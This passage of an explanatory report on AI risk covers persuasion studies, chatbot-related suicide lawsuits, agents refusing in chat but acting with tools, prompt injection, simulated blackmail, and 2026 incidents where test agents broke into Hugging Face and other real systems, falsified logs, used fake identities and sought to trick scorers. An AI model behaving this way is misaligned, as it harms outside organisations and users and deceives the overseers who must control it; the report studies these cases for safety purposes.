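The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they supply. They wrote about 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took around 95 seconds. When the researchers held the models to human length and speed, their lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Groups that made more of these claims changed more opinions, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of the partner's writing was false.

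This weakens the safeguard of having a person read an AI's advice before acting on it. A reader who cannot check 37 claims in 15 minutes may be persuaded by how many there are. Developers might partly reduce this risk by making a system write less and more slowly, though few customers would welcome that.

In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Before deciding, 1,528 of them talked to Claude Opus 4.6 and 1,019 talked to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity from 2016 to 2023. Compared with a control group of 341, the model raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

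Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, the models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the models nor the human persuaders any longer had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. But in most cases these participants had discussed an issue only once, and many people use chatbots every day. The experiments do not show whether repeated conversations would sustain the change or add to it.

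The experiments tested models that had been instructed to persuade, so they are weak evidence of how often chatbots push users towards a view unprompted. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with at most £1 at stake. Developers' own tests can be even less realistic. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run an influence campaign, and the model scored high enough to raise concern. But the targets were simulated people, and the company called the result inconclusive.

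### Harm to the users themselves

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, that unintentionally made it flatter its users. People posted examples of the chatbot praising bad ideas and endorsing irrational beliefs, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which favoured flattering replies and weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the measured results looked good and OpenAI released it anyway.

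The more serious accusations, still unproven, concern suicide and delusions. CBS News' *ChatGPT served as "suicide coach" in man's death, lawsuit alleges* describes a suit by the mother of Austin Gordon, a 40-year-old Colorado man who died in November 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT became his confidant, romanticised death and encouraged him to end his life, and that OpenAI designed the product to foster unhealthy dependence. OpenAI called the death a "very tragic situation" and said it had continued to train ChatGPT to recognise distress and direct people to real-world support.

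In October 2026, Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits. One concerns Mathias Habib, a Lebanese boy who died at 15. His parents say he had used ChatGPT for almost three years for things like homework and hiking routes, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). They allege that from January 2026 it drew him from Stoic philosophy into nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. They also allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died, and that OpenAI alerted nobody. *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* (Berg, 2026) reports a separate case, in which a man with bipolar disorder claims that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Some plaintiffs also allege that OpenAI shortened GPT-4o's safety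 testing to release it before a rival's model.

A legal complaint gives one side's account before a court has tested it. Even with an accurate transcript, it would be hard to tell whether the chatbot caused the harm, since people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in crisis. The number of lawsuits is also a poor guide to the number of cases of harm, because it depends on publicity, lawyers, and whether families find the conversations.

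The companies' own figures are broader, but they count warning signs. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. In January 2026, Anthropic researchers published an analysis of about 1.5 million Claude conversations and found that roughly one in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality. None of these figures measures how many people a chatbot made worse, since some people in distress will have found the conversation helpful and others would have been just as unwell without it. To measure the harm, researchers would have to compare similar people who did and did not use a chatbot, or who used different versions of one.

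Gradual harm is also hard to find before release. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic criticised single-question tests. A model may answer the first question well and fail after several more. A model that refuses every question about suicide can score high on safety while giving no support to somebody who needs it. Anthropic recommends simulating whole conversations and failing a model that responds inappropriately at any point.

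OpenAI has put the number of weekly ChatGPT users at 1.2 billion. If some harm reaches one user in a million each week, the number of people affected is:

*1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200 a week*

If they were different people every week, that would come to about 62,000 in a year. Testing would probably miss a harm this rare. A developer that simulated 10,000 users for a week would have about a 1% chance of seeing a single case, and would need about three million simulated users for a 95% chance. But rare benefits add up too. If ChatGPT also led two users in a million to get help they would not otherwise have sought, it could prevent more harm of this kind than it caused. The one-in-a-million rate is an illustration, and nobody has established the real one.

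### Which of these harms could become catastrophic?

Psychological harm to users can be fatal, and across a billion users it could add up to a public health problem. It is more limited than an epidemic because each case needs its own conversation, so the total grows roughly in line with use. A company can also withdraw the model responsible, as OpenAI did with the flattering update. The harm would grow fastest if a new version had a serious flaw, since that version could reach most users within days. People noticed the flattery almost at once, but a subtler flaw could harm users for months before anyone connected the cases.

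Persuasion could contribute to a catastrophe if it swayed people with unusual power. A person with a harmful aim, or a misaligned system, would have to reach those people, talk to them often enough that the effect did not fade, and get them to do something drastic and hard to reverse, such as starting a war or removing the controls on the system itself. The experiments support only the beginning of this process. Shifting a stranger's opinion on a policy by 13 points, or getting another 21 pence for charity, is far easier than convincing an official to break the rules. But only a few people might need to be persuaded. Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that a misaligned system could persuade the people who are supposed to audit it, in which case public opinion would not matter.

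Biological misuse has the clearest route to mass death. An attacker must get useful advice despite the safeguards, recognise the errors in it, obtain materials and a place to work, succeed at the manual work, and release something that spreads. A chatbot can help with knowledge and planning, but the attacker has to supply the rest. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 groups attempt this and each has a one in 1,000 chance of success. The expected number of successes is 0.1. If chatbots made each group 1.4 times as likely to succeed, it would rise to 0.14, and if they also encouraged twice as many groups to try, it would reach 0.28. These numbers are small, but one success could kill millions of people, so a chatbot's help could matter a great deal even if its effect were too small for a trial of 153 people to detect.

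The laboratory trial suggests that much of the protection comes from the work people still have to do themselves. Software is beginning to take over some of that work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that can increasingly do some biological design work on their own, and warns that experts can use them to test far more designs than before.

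## Does the same model behave worse when it is given tools and autonomy?

An agent can do more harm than a chatbot because it can do more things. Tools might also change how the model behaves, so that it agrees to requests it would refuse in conversation, or takes harmful steps that nobody requested. The cleanest test is to give the same model the same request as a chatbot and as an agent. Comparing one company's chatbot with another company's agent would mix the effect of the tools with every other difference between the models.

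### Refusing in chat, acting with tools

*Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024), an early comparison of this kind, found that models that refused a harmful request in conversation carried it out when they controlled a web browser. *AgentHarm*, a benchmark from the same year, tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on harmful tasks that take several tool calls. It recorded whether the model refused and, if not, how much of the task it could finish. Several leading models went along with many of the tasks although nobody had tried to trick them. The benchmark counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained nothing else, so a model that raised a legal objection and then helped did not count as refusing.

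Refusals depended on the model as well as the setting. In *SafeArena* (2025), a later test of web agents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused about 58% of plainly worded harmful tasks, while Qwen-2-VL-72B refused hardly any.

In most comparisons, newer models also behave worse with tools, but the size of the effect varies widely. In *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026), a model refused 58% of harmful requests as a chatbot and 3% of the same requests as an agent. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that process images as well as text. Tools raised every model's rate of failing to refuse on all three sets of harmful requests, but the average increase was only 5.7 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6, which had the lowest failure rate without tools, rose from 13.6% to 18.1%.

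Agent software can also make a model either more or less likely to give harmful answers. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared OpenAI models on their own with the same models inside agents built for scientific research. An automated adversary got harmful answers from GPT-5.5 in 2% of cases when the model ran on its own, and in 60% when it ran inside either of two agents. With the older GPT-5.2, one of those agents lowered the adversary's success rate from 56% to 36%. These differences are large, though each figure comes from a single run of 50 cases, which is too few for small differences to mean much.

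The same study shows that refusal rates alone can be a misleading measure of harm. GPT-6 Luna, from the same family as OpenAI's flagship Astra, explicitly refused 46% of direct harmful requests on its own but only 8.7% inside a drug-research agent. Yet only 2.7% of requests produced a harmful answer when the model ran on its own, and 1.3% did inside the agent. An agent that doesn't refuse may still fail at the task or return something harmless.

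In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) measured actions directly. They wrote matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, and gave each to five models, first without tools and then with tools for actions such as placing trades or changing a student's grade. They used simple rules to flag unsafe tool calls, such as those that skipped a required authorisation or asked for protected data. The table covers 384 harmful requests per model under ordinary prompting.

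| Model | Requests not refused in chat | Requests leading to an unsafe tool call | Unsafe calls among requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 25% | 54% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 57% | 35% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 17% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 33% | 11% | 10% |

The study's main result, shown in the last column, is that every model took unsafe actions on some requests it had refused in chat, so a developer cannot certify an agent by testing its chat replies. It is less clear whether the models behaved worse overall. Qwen3 clearly did, but Mistral, Gemma and Command R made unsafe tool calls on fewer requests than they had failed to refuse in chat. The two columns are not quite comparable, because a chat reply that isn't a refusal can still be harmless. The unsafe-call figures are also low partly because models sometimes called no tool.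 Command R called one on only 11% of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe.

Two features of the design may inflate the last column. The requests with tools named the tools to use, so the wording changed along with the setting. And if a model's answers vary between attempts, it would accept some of the refused requests on a second try even in chat. Repeating the chat condition would show how much of the gap comes from this variation. The five models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026.

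*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested stronger models, including GPT-5.2 and a version of Claude. Most of its 17,420 test cases were attempts to get around the models' safety training. It measured how often a model refused in words but made a forbidden tool call anyway. The rate was below 10% for five of the six models. GPT-5.2's was 21%, rising to 28% when the instructions encouraged the use of tools. Adding safety reminders to the instructions raised GPT-5.2's share of safe runs from 31% to 73% and brought Claude's to 95%. Reminders also helped in Gupta and colleagues' tests. Gemma's unsafe calls on refused requests fell from 25% to 3%, but Qwen3's fell only from 63% to 39%.

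The gap has therefore not closed, but it is not universal. It can be a few percentage points among the better-defended models, and changing the instructions or software can shrink, widen or occasionally reverse it.

### Why tools might change behaviour

The leading explanation is that developers teach refusal mostly in dialogue, where a model learns to answer a harmful request with a sentence such as "I can't help with that". A tool call is a different kind of output, so this habit may not carry over to it.

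Gupta and colleagues looked for signs of this inside the models. A model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, contain a pattern that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and is closely related to refusal. When tools were present, the pattern was weaker in four of the five models. In all five, a weaker pattern predicted an unsafe call, with scores between 0.76 and 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, mostly because the model stopped using the tool rather than using it safely. Weakened refusal is therefore part of the cause, but only a minor part in most of the models. *Tool Specifications Matter* adds that harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart in the activations when the same model receives them in an agent's format.

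Long tasks may add a separate problem, the dilution of instructions. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the scaffolding replaces the record of a task with a summary when it grows too long. If the summary keeps the goal but omits a restriction, the model continues without that restriction. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026) that such summaries played a part in a security incident of its own. But dilution cannot explain the whole gap, because Gupta and colleagues' agents had no memory or software for planning over many steps and still acted on requests they had refused in chat. To measure the effect of dilution, researchers would have to lengthen the task while keeping the request and the tools the same.

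Agents are also exposed to prompt injection, because they read web pages and emails written by strangers. The user's request is harmless, so the model has nothing to refuse at the start. Developers have made progress on this problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. In one test, both models encountered instructions on a simulated message board to disclose private information or approve illicit access. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and Astra in none. In a separate benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed fell from 27.0% with Sol to 8.5% with Astra.

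On OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks, up from 96.23%. That sounds almost perfect, but exposure matters. If attacks succeeded independently at the remaining rate, an agent that met 100 of them would follow at least one with a probability of:

*1 − 0.9979¹⁰⁰ ≈ 19%*

Few users will meet 100 attacks, but an agent that reads email all day for a large company might.

The last proposed cause is that developers train agents partly by rewarding them for completing tasks, which may teach a model to treat access restrictions as obstacles to get around. OpenAI attributes most misaligned behaviour in coding to the model's eagerness to complete the task and its tendency to assume that anything not clearly prohibited is allowed. In one OpenAI test, the model meets a barrier such as an "access denied" error. Sol looked for another way to complete the task in 64% of runs, and Astra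 did so in 19%. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability.

These results fit the explanation but don't rule out others. A model might also bypass a barrier because it misread the warning or thought the user would approve. To settle the question, researchers could train two copies of a model that differed only in how strongly the training rewarded completion, then give both the same blocked task.

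### Simulated blackmail

In the comparisons of chat and tools, a person always asks for something harmful. Anthropic's 2025 *Agentic Misalignment* simulations tested whether a model would choose a harmful act on its own. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers a harmless business goal and control of an email account at an invented company. In the best-known scenario, the model read emails showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to expose the affair in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%. In other scenarios, models committed corporate espionage and, in the most extreme case, took actions that could have led to a person's death.

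*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reproduces part of Anthropic's account, which attributes the behaviour to "deliberate strategic reasoning" rather than confusion. The models wrote out reasons for the threat before making it, but a model simulating a character would do the same, so the reasons do not show whether a lasting goal motivated the threat.

Critics objected that the scenarios were contrived. The secret, the deadline and the means of making a threat all arrived together, and the model had few other ways to avoid replacement. A model trained on fiction might have recognised the plot and continued it as a story would. One of Anthropic's own results complicates this objection. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was in a test. If it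 had been playing along with what it took to be fiction, it should have blackmailed more often when it said it was in a test. But the runs were grouped by the model's own statements, and whatever led it to call a run real may also have made blackmail more likely.

The simulations showed that ordinary safety training had not ruled out blackmail in models from every major developer tested. The rates do not predict how often office agents will blackmail anyone, and Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no such case in real use. The simulations are weaker evidence on the difference between chatbots and agents, because a chatbot shown the same emails might have drafted the same threat, although a person would have had to send it.

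Newer models do better on a comparable test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator whose results appear in OpenAI's system card, gave models a simulated research task in which they could falsify data to influence a study of AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 17 of 10,000. AISI found no instance of Astra sabotaging safety research unprompted. But Apollo did not draw strong conclusions from Astra's low rates of misbehaviour, because it had only three days for its tests and because, at the highest reasoning setting, Astra mentioned in about half the samples that it might be under evaluation.

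### Two tests, opposite results

Two tests from September 2026 rank the same pair of OpenAI models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, the models used browsers and office software for jobs such as handling email, managing projects and recording sales. The designers deliberately made mistakes likely by including ambiguous instructions and easily confused files, but each task could be completed safely. A run counted as misaligned if it resulted in, for example, an unauthorised purchase, a data leak or a message the user had not approved.

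AISI's simulation put the models in a difficult cybersecurity exercise where earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. AISI tested whether they would leave the exercise and carry out a supply-chain attack by slipping malicious code into software that other people will install. It designed the test after real incidents. In one of AISI's own, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), an Anthropic model attempted such an attack on outsiders. Other language models simulated all the tools, so nothing could reach a real system.

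| Test | What the rate counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, computer and browser use | Runs with a misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with rules on when to ask the user | Runs with a misaligned outcome | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| AISI, simulated cyber exercise | Runs with a completed attack outside the exercise | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The AISI rates come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), which adds that the still older GPT-5.5 completed no attacks. Both tests ran without some of the protections that customers' agents have. AISI switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber activity, and thinks they would probably have stopped much of what it saw.

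Part of the reversal is a matter of ability. A completed attack requires a model that tries and a model that succeeds:

*rate of completed attacks = chance of trying × chance of success after trying*

A model that tries often can still score well on this measure if it lacks the skill to succeed. Astra is a much better attacker than Sol. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security company Irregular, Astra succeeded in 59% of attempts at long cyber scenarios, compared with 27% for Sol. AISI later built a hardened simulated company network, which Astra broke into in every completed run and Sol in none, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Because the models were told to break in, this test measured their skill rather than their obedience.

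If Sol had tried as often as it did but succeeded at Astra's rate on Irregular's scenarios, its 6.3% would have risen to about 14%. This adjustment is crude because the two sets of scenarios differ, but it suggests that greater skill explains a good part of the increase and that Astra also tried more often or persisted longer. AISI reports that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned attack activity than the older models, including inventing false identities to deceive developers.

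The temptations also differ between the tests. An office agent can behave carefully and still finish its job. In AISI's exercise the legitimate route had already failed, so a model that stayed within bounds would probably end with nothing, and a trained eagerness to finish would do the most damage there. But difficulty cannot be the full explanation, because OpenAI's own test also used extremely hard cyber problems, with a tempting weakness planted in the surrounding systems. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol attacked the planted weakness in 55.4% of runs and Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that this test covers only two planted services, and Astra's good conduct towards them evidently did not extend to AISI's simulated internet.

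Astra's behaviour depended heavily on its instructions. The system card gives figures from what appears to be an earlier version of AISI's test. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra carried out the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. When they more explicitly ruled it out, Astra did so in 2 of 500. This fits OpenAI's diagnosis that its models assume they may do whatever nobody has forbidden. It also means that an operator can prevent most of these attacks with an explicit restriction, but only if someone thinks of it beforehand.

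Astra's habit of asking permission may help explain both results, because asking can prevent an unwanted purchase when a user is watching but gives little protection when nobody is there to refuse. OpenAI trained Astra to be careful before consequential actions and to follow rules about when to get the user's approval. In an office, a person would answer these requests, but in AISI's simulation Astra got an automated reply with the instruction to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as consent, even in some runs where it had identified the reply as automated in its reasoning. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

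The hardest problem for both tests is that a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that no one could be hurt, 29.2% overstates the danger. OpenAI's figure of 3.4% could instead be too low, because Astra may have behaved well after recognising the tests. OpenAI has some evidence against this second possibility. It replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' coding tasks with both models and excluded those in which either mentioned being evaluated. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious violations than the other model, though a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Even a model that attacks only when it believes its setting is fake could be dangerous, because in earlier incidents models from other developers wrongly described parts of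 their surroundings as simulated before attacking real targets.

Both teams built their scenarios to provoke failures, so neither percentage is an estimate of how often agents misbehave in everyday use. In the replayed coding tasks, a monitor flagged serious violations by Astra in 34 of 54,218 cases (0.063%), compared with 0.135% for Sol. At Astra's rate, a million similar tasks would produce roughly 630 violations, such as deleting stored data without approval or disabling a monitoring system. On this evidence, Astra is the safer agent for an employer who wants fewer unauthorised purchases and leaks. Catastrophic risk depends more on the rare runs in which a highly capable model abandons its assigned limits, and on AISI's test Astra completed such an attack more than four times as often as Sol.

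## What have AI agents done to real systems without permission?

The agents in AISI's simulation could not reach a real system, but agents in earlier tests had done so. In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents they were testing had attacked outside organisations without permission. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke in, but those in AISI's tests failed.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

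Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents that broke into it had started on ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI was running on its models. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, gave some of them enough computing power to run for days, and meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. It switched off its cyber filters to measure the most its models could do.

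On July 8, some of the agents began leaving messages for one another in an internal service that they all used to install software. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts about 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files by July 13. About 95% of the agents in the attack that followed ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not intend to release it.

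Most of these agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no solution. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30% to 40% of the target programs, the specified flaw does not lead to the flag. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

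The agents reached the public internet through a previously unknown flaw in the shared service. On July 10, one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. The next morning the same agent got Hugging Face's servers to release private files, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands on those servers. About 700 agents took part, a small minority of all those OpenAI had launched. But more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack took part.

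### What METR concluded about the agents' reasons

Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and written reasoning. They found that the agents had worked out how to calculate any task's flag within hours of setting up the board. But the agents had also read the ExploitGym paper, and they expected an automatic scorer to check how they had obtained the flag. They wanted to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it, and Hugging Face might hold useful records of other agents' attempts.

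Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 expressed interest in the scorer, and 89 expressed interest in finding a solution or the records of earlier attempts. METR concludes that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, while OpenAI's report places more emphasis on a search for solutions. The two accounts overlap because the same records could have served either purpose. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never turned on the check that the agents were trying to defeat, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated.

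The agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR found no case in which an agent concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the test. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Ethical objections sometimes changed what an agent did. One refused to take part, another held back from restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, and a third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, but none did.

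Agents also falsified parts of the record of their own actions. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, always apparently as small trials of the technique. In the cases it examined, the agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer rather than people. But agents did mislead Hugging Face by giving malicious code harmless-sounding descriptions.

These conclusions about motive are less certain than the count of who took part, because an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what drove its behaviour. There was also far too much of this reasoning for three people to read, so METR delegated much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR could not rule out that Sol had misled it. OpenAI chose the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. METR accepted no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access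 to OpenAI's models. The inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

### The damage and its discovery

According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the production workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for its cloud accounts and internal messaging. According to an account reproduced in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), the only customer content they accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but it had to rebuild the compromised machines and replace credentials. While preparing the attack, the agents had also taken over a program that a customer of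 the cloud company Modal was running, and stored files in a user's account at another company.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its monitoring software, which uses a language model to sort security alerts, connected several signals. On July 16, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous agent system had broken in, but the company did not know whose system it was. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data.

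On July 19, another alert led OpenAI to investigate a break-in on its own research systems. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that they had already been cancelled. Hugging Face had also seen the name of OpenAI's internal service and the same third-party storage account in its own evidence. The attribution is about as firm as it could be, because the two companies' evidence matches and OpenAI has admitted responsibility.

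Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed earlier chances to prevent the attack. In late May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the shared service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic crashed the service on July 4. OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access, fixed the flaws it knew of, and resumed its hacking tests on July 7. Those in charge of incident response had not understood the importance of the message board, and a new one appeared the next day.

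### Three organisations that Anthropic's agents breached

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest case was in April. Each run was a hacking exercise against an invented target, and Claude was told in the prompt that there was no internet access. But internet access was available because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the exercises.

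In four of the runs, the invented company's name matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the invented target, found the real company instead, and obtained credentials and access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the system was real but carried on.

In another run, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for Python code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company that was scanning new packages for malware, and Mythos 5 used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet were real. It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it saw gave the year as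 2026.

In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after identifying the company as unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic suggests that newer models may respond better, but warns against concluding much from three cases that were not a controlled comparison.

The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. The attribution comes from Anthropic's own transcripts, which it reviewed with Irregular. When Anthropic published its account, it was still discussing an independent review with METR.

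### AISI's tests on the live internet

AISI's tests ran from July 25 to 28, days after OpenAI had gone public. AISI's *Incident Report* says AISI deliberately gave agents open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what the models could do for an attacker. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to figures quoted in Cyber Daily. AISI catalogued 19 such actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of them to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol, and says unusual data transfers had alerted AISI's staff.

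Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, describes the most striking case, in which an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026) in *Incident Report*. But AISI had not anticipated behaviour this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. One possible cause, according to Out-Law, is that nobody had told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

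| Case | Setting | Human error | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face | Hacking test, filters off | Impossible tasks, a shared service with flaws, warnings that staff missed or dismissed | Stolen credentials, code and some private data; rebuilt machines |
| Opus 4.7 and a company with the same name as the target | Hacking test, filters off | Internet access that the testers did not know about | Stolen credentials and access to live data |
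| Mythos 5 and the PyPI package | The same | The same | Malicious code on 15 systems; one company breached |
| Anthropic's research model and an unrelated company | The same | The same | One application breached |
| Mythos 5 and Sol in AISI's tests | Hacking test, open internet, some filters off | No clear rules about conduct online | None known |

### Could a chatbot have done it?

A chatbot with no tools could have written much of the malicious code and the messages from the invented identities, but a person would have had to carry out the attacks by entering the commands, publishing the package or opening the fake accounts. Hugging Face's log of the attack contains more than 17,000 events. If each had needed 30 seconds of a person's time, the work would have taken about 142 hours, but the intrusion lasted less than three days.

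A person would also have known things that the agents got wrong. Anyone asked to upload a package to PyPI would have known that the site was real, and Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realized from the lengths Mythos 5 went to that this was no longer just an exercise. A tester following a chatbot's advice would have had to decide to log in to Hugging Face with a stranger's credentials. Some people would do that, and a criminal could use a chatbot's help to attack Hugging Face deliberately. But nobody wanted these attacks, and they could happen anyway only because the models were able to act.

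### Faulty test set-ups or unauthorised goals?

On one reading, these were configuration failures with limited damage. Anthropic considers its own cases closer to operational failures than alignment failures, and says it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent there "wasn't trying to break things" (Fortune, 2026). Software can also escape an experiment without having any goals. Schneier compares the case to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread across the early internet in 1988, and asks why OpenAI has not been charged under the kind of law used to prosecute the worm's creator.

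Configuration explains how the agents could reach real systems, but not why they kept going once they had evidence that an attack was real or out of scope. Opus 4.7 continued, as did most of the OpenAI agents that noted the problem in their reasoning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the agents' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". On this second reading, the agents didn't need a secret ambition to act as they did, because they were still pursuing a passing score after running out of permitted ways to get one.

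The Hugging Face case fits part of the older theory about instrumental goals. Of the 100 agents whose motives METR classified, 66 showed interest in getting credentials or shared infrastructure, which would be useful for many purposes. There is less evidence of self-preservation. Several agents agreed to experiments that were likely to crash their runs or make them fail their tasks, because the results would help the others. But some of them already thought they were unlikely to pass, and ending one run does not end the model, so this is weak evidence about whether such a model would resist being retired. The agents may also have cooperated because OpenAI had trained its models to work in teams, and METR notes that they may have treated messages on the board as instructions.

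All the attacks in the table happened in hacking tests, where the agent's job was to break into something and the usual filters were off, so they are a poor sample of what agents do in ordinary work. OpenAI found in preliminary experiments that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the software and instructions that customers get. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

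However, OpenAI's investigation found similar behaviour in training tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. In May, an agent completing a spreadsheet could not open the files it needed, so it tried to break into the shared service to get online. Another, looking for a protein database, used a Hugging Face credential that someone had left exposed. A third had to give a social media post a particular time but had no button for it, so it took full control of its machine to change the time. The training process rewarded it for succeeding. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. Agents already tended to go around barriers before the hacking tests, which made the attacks more skilful and more damaging.

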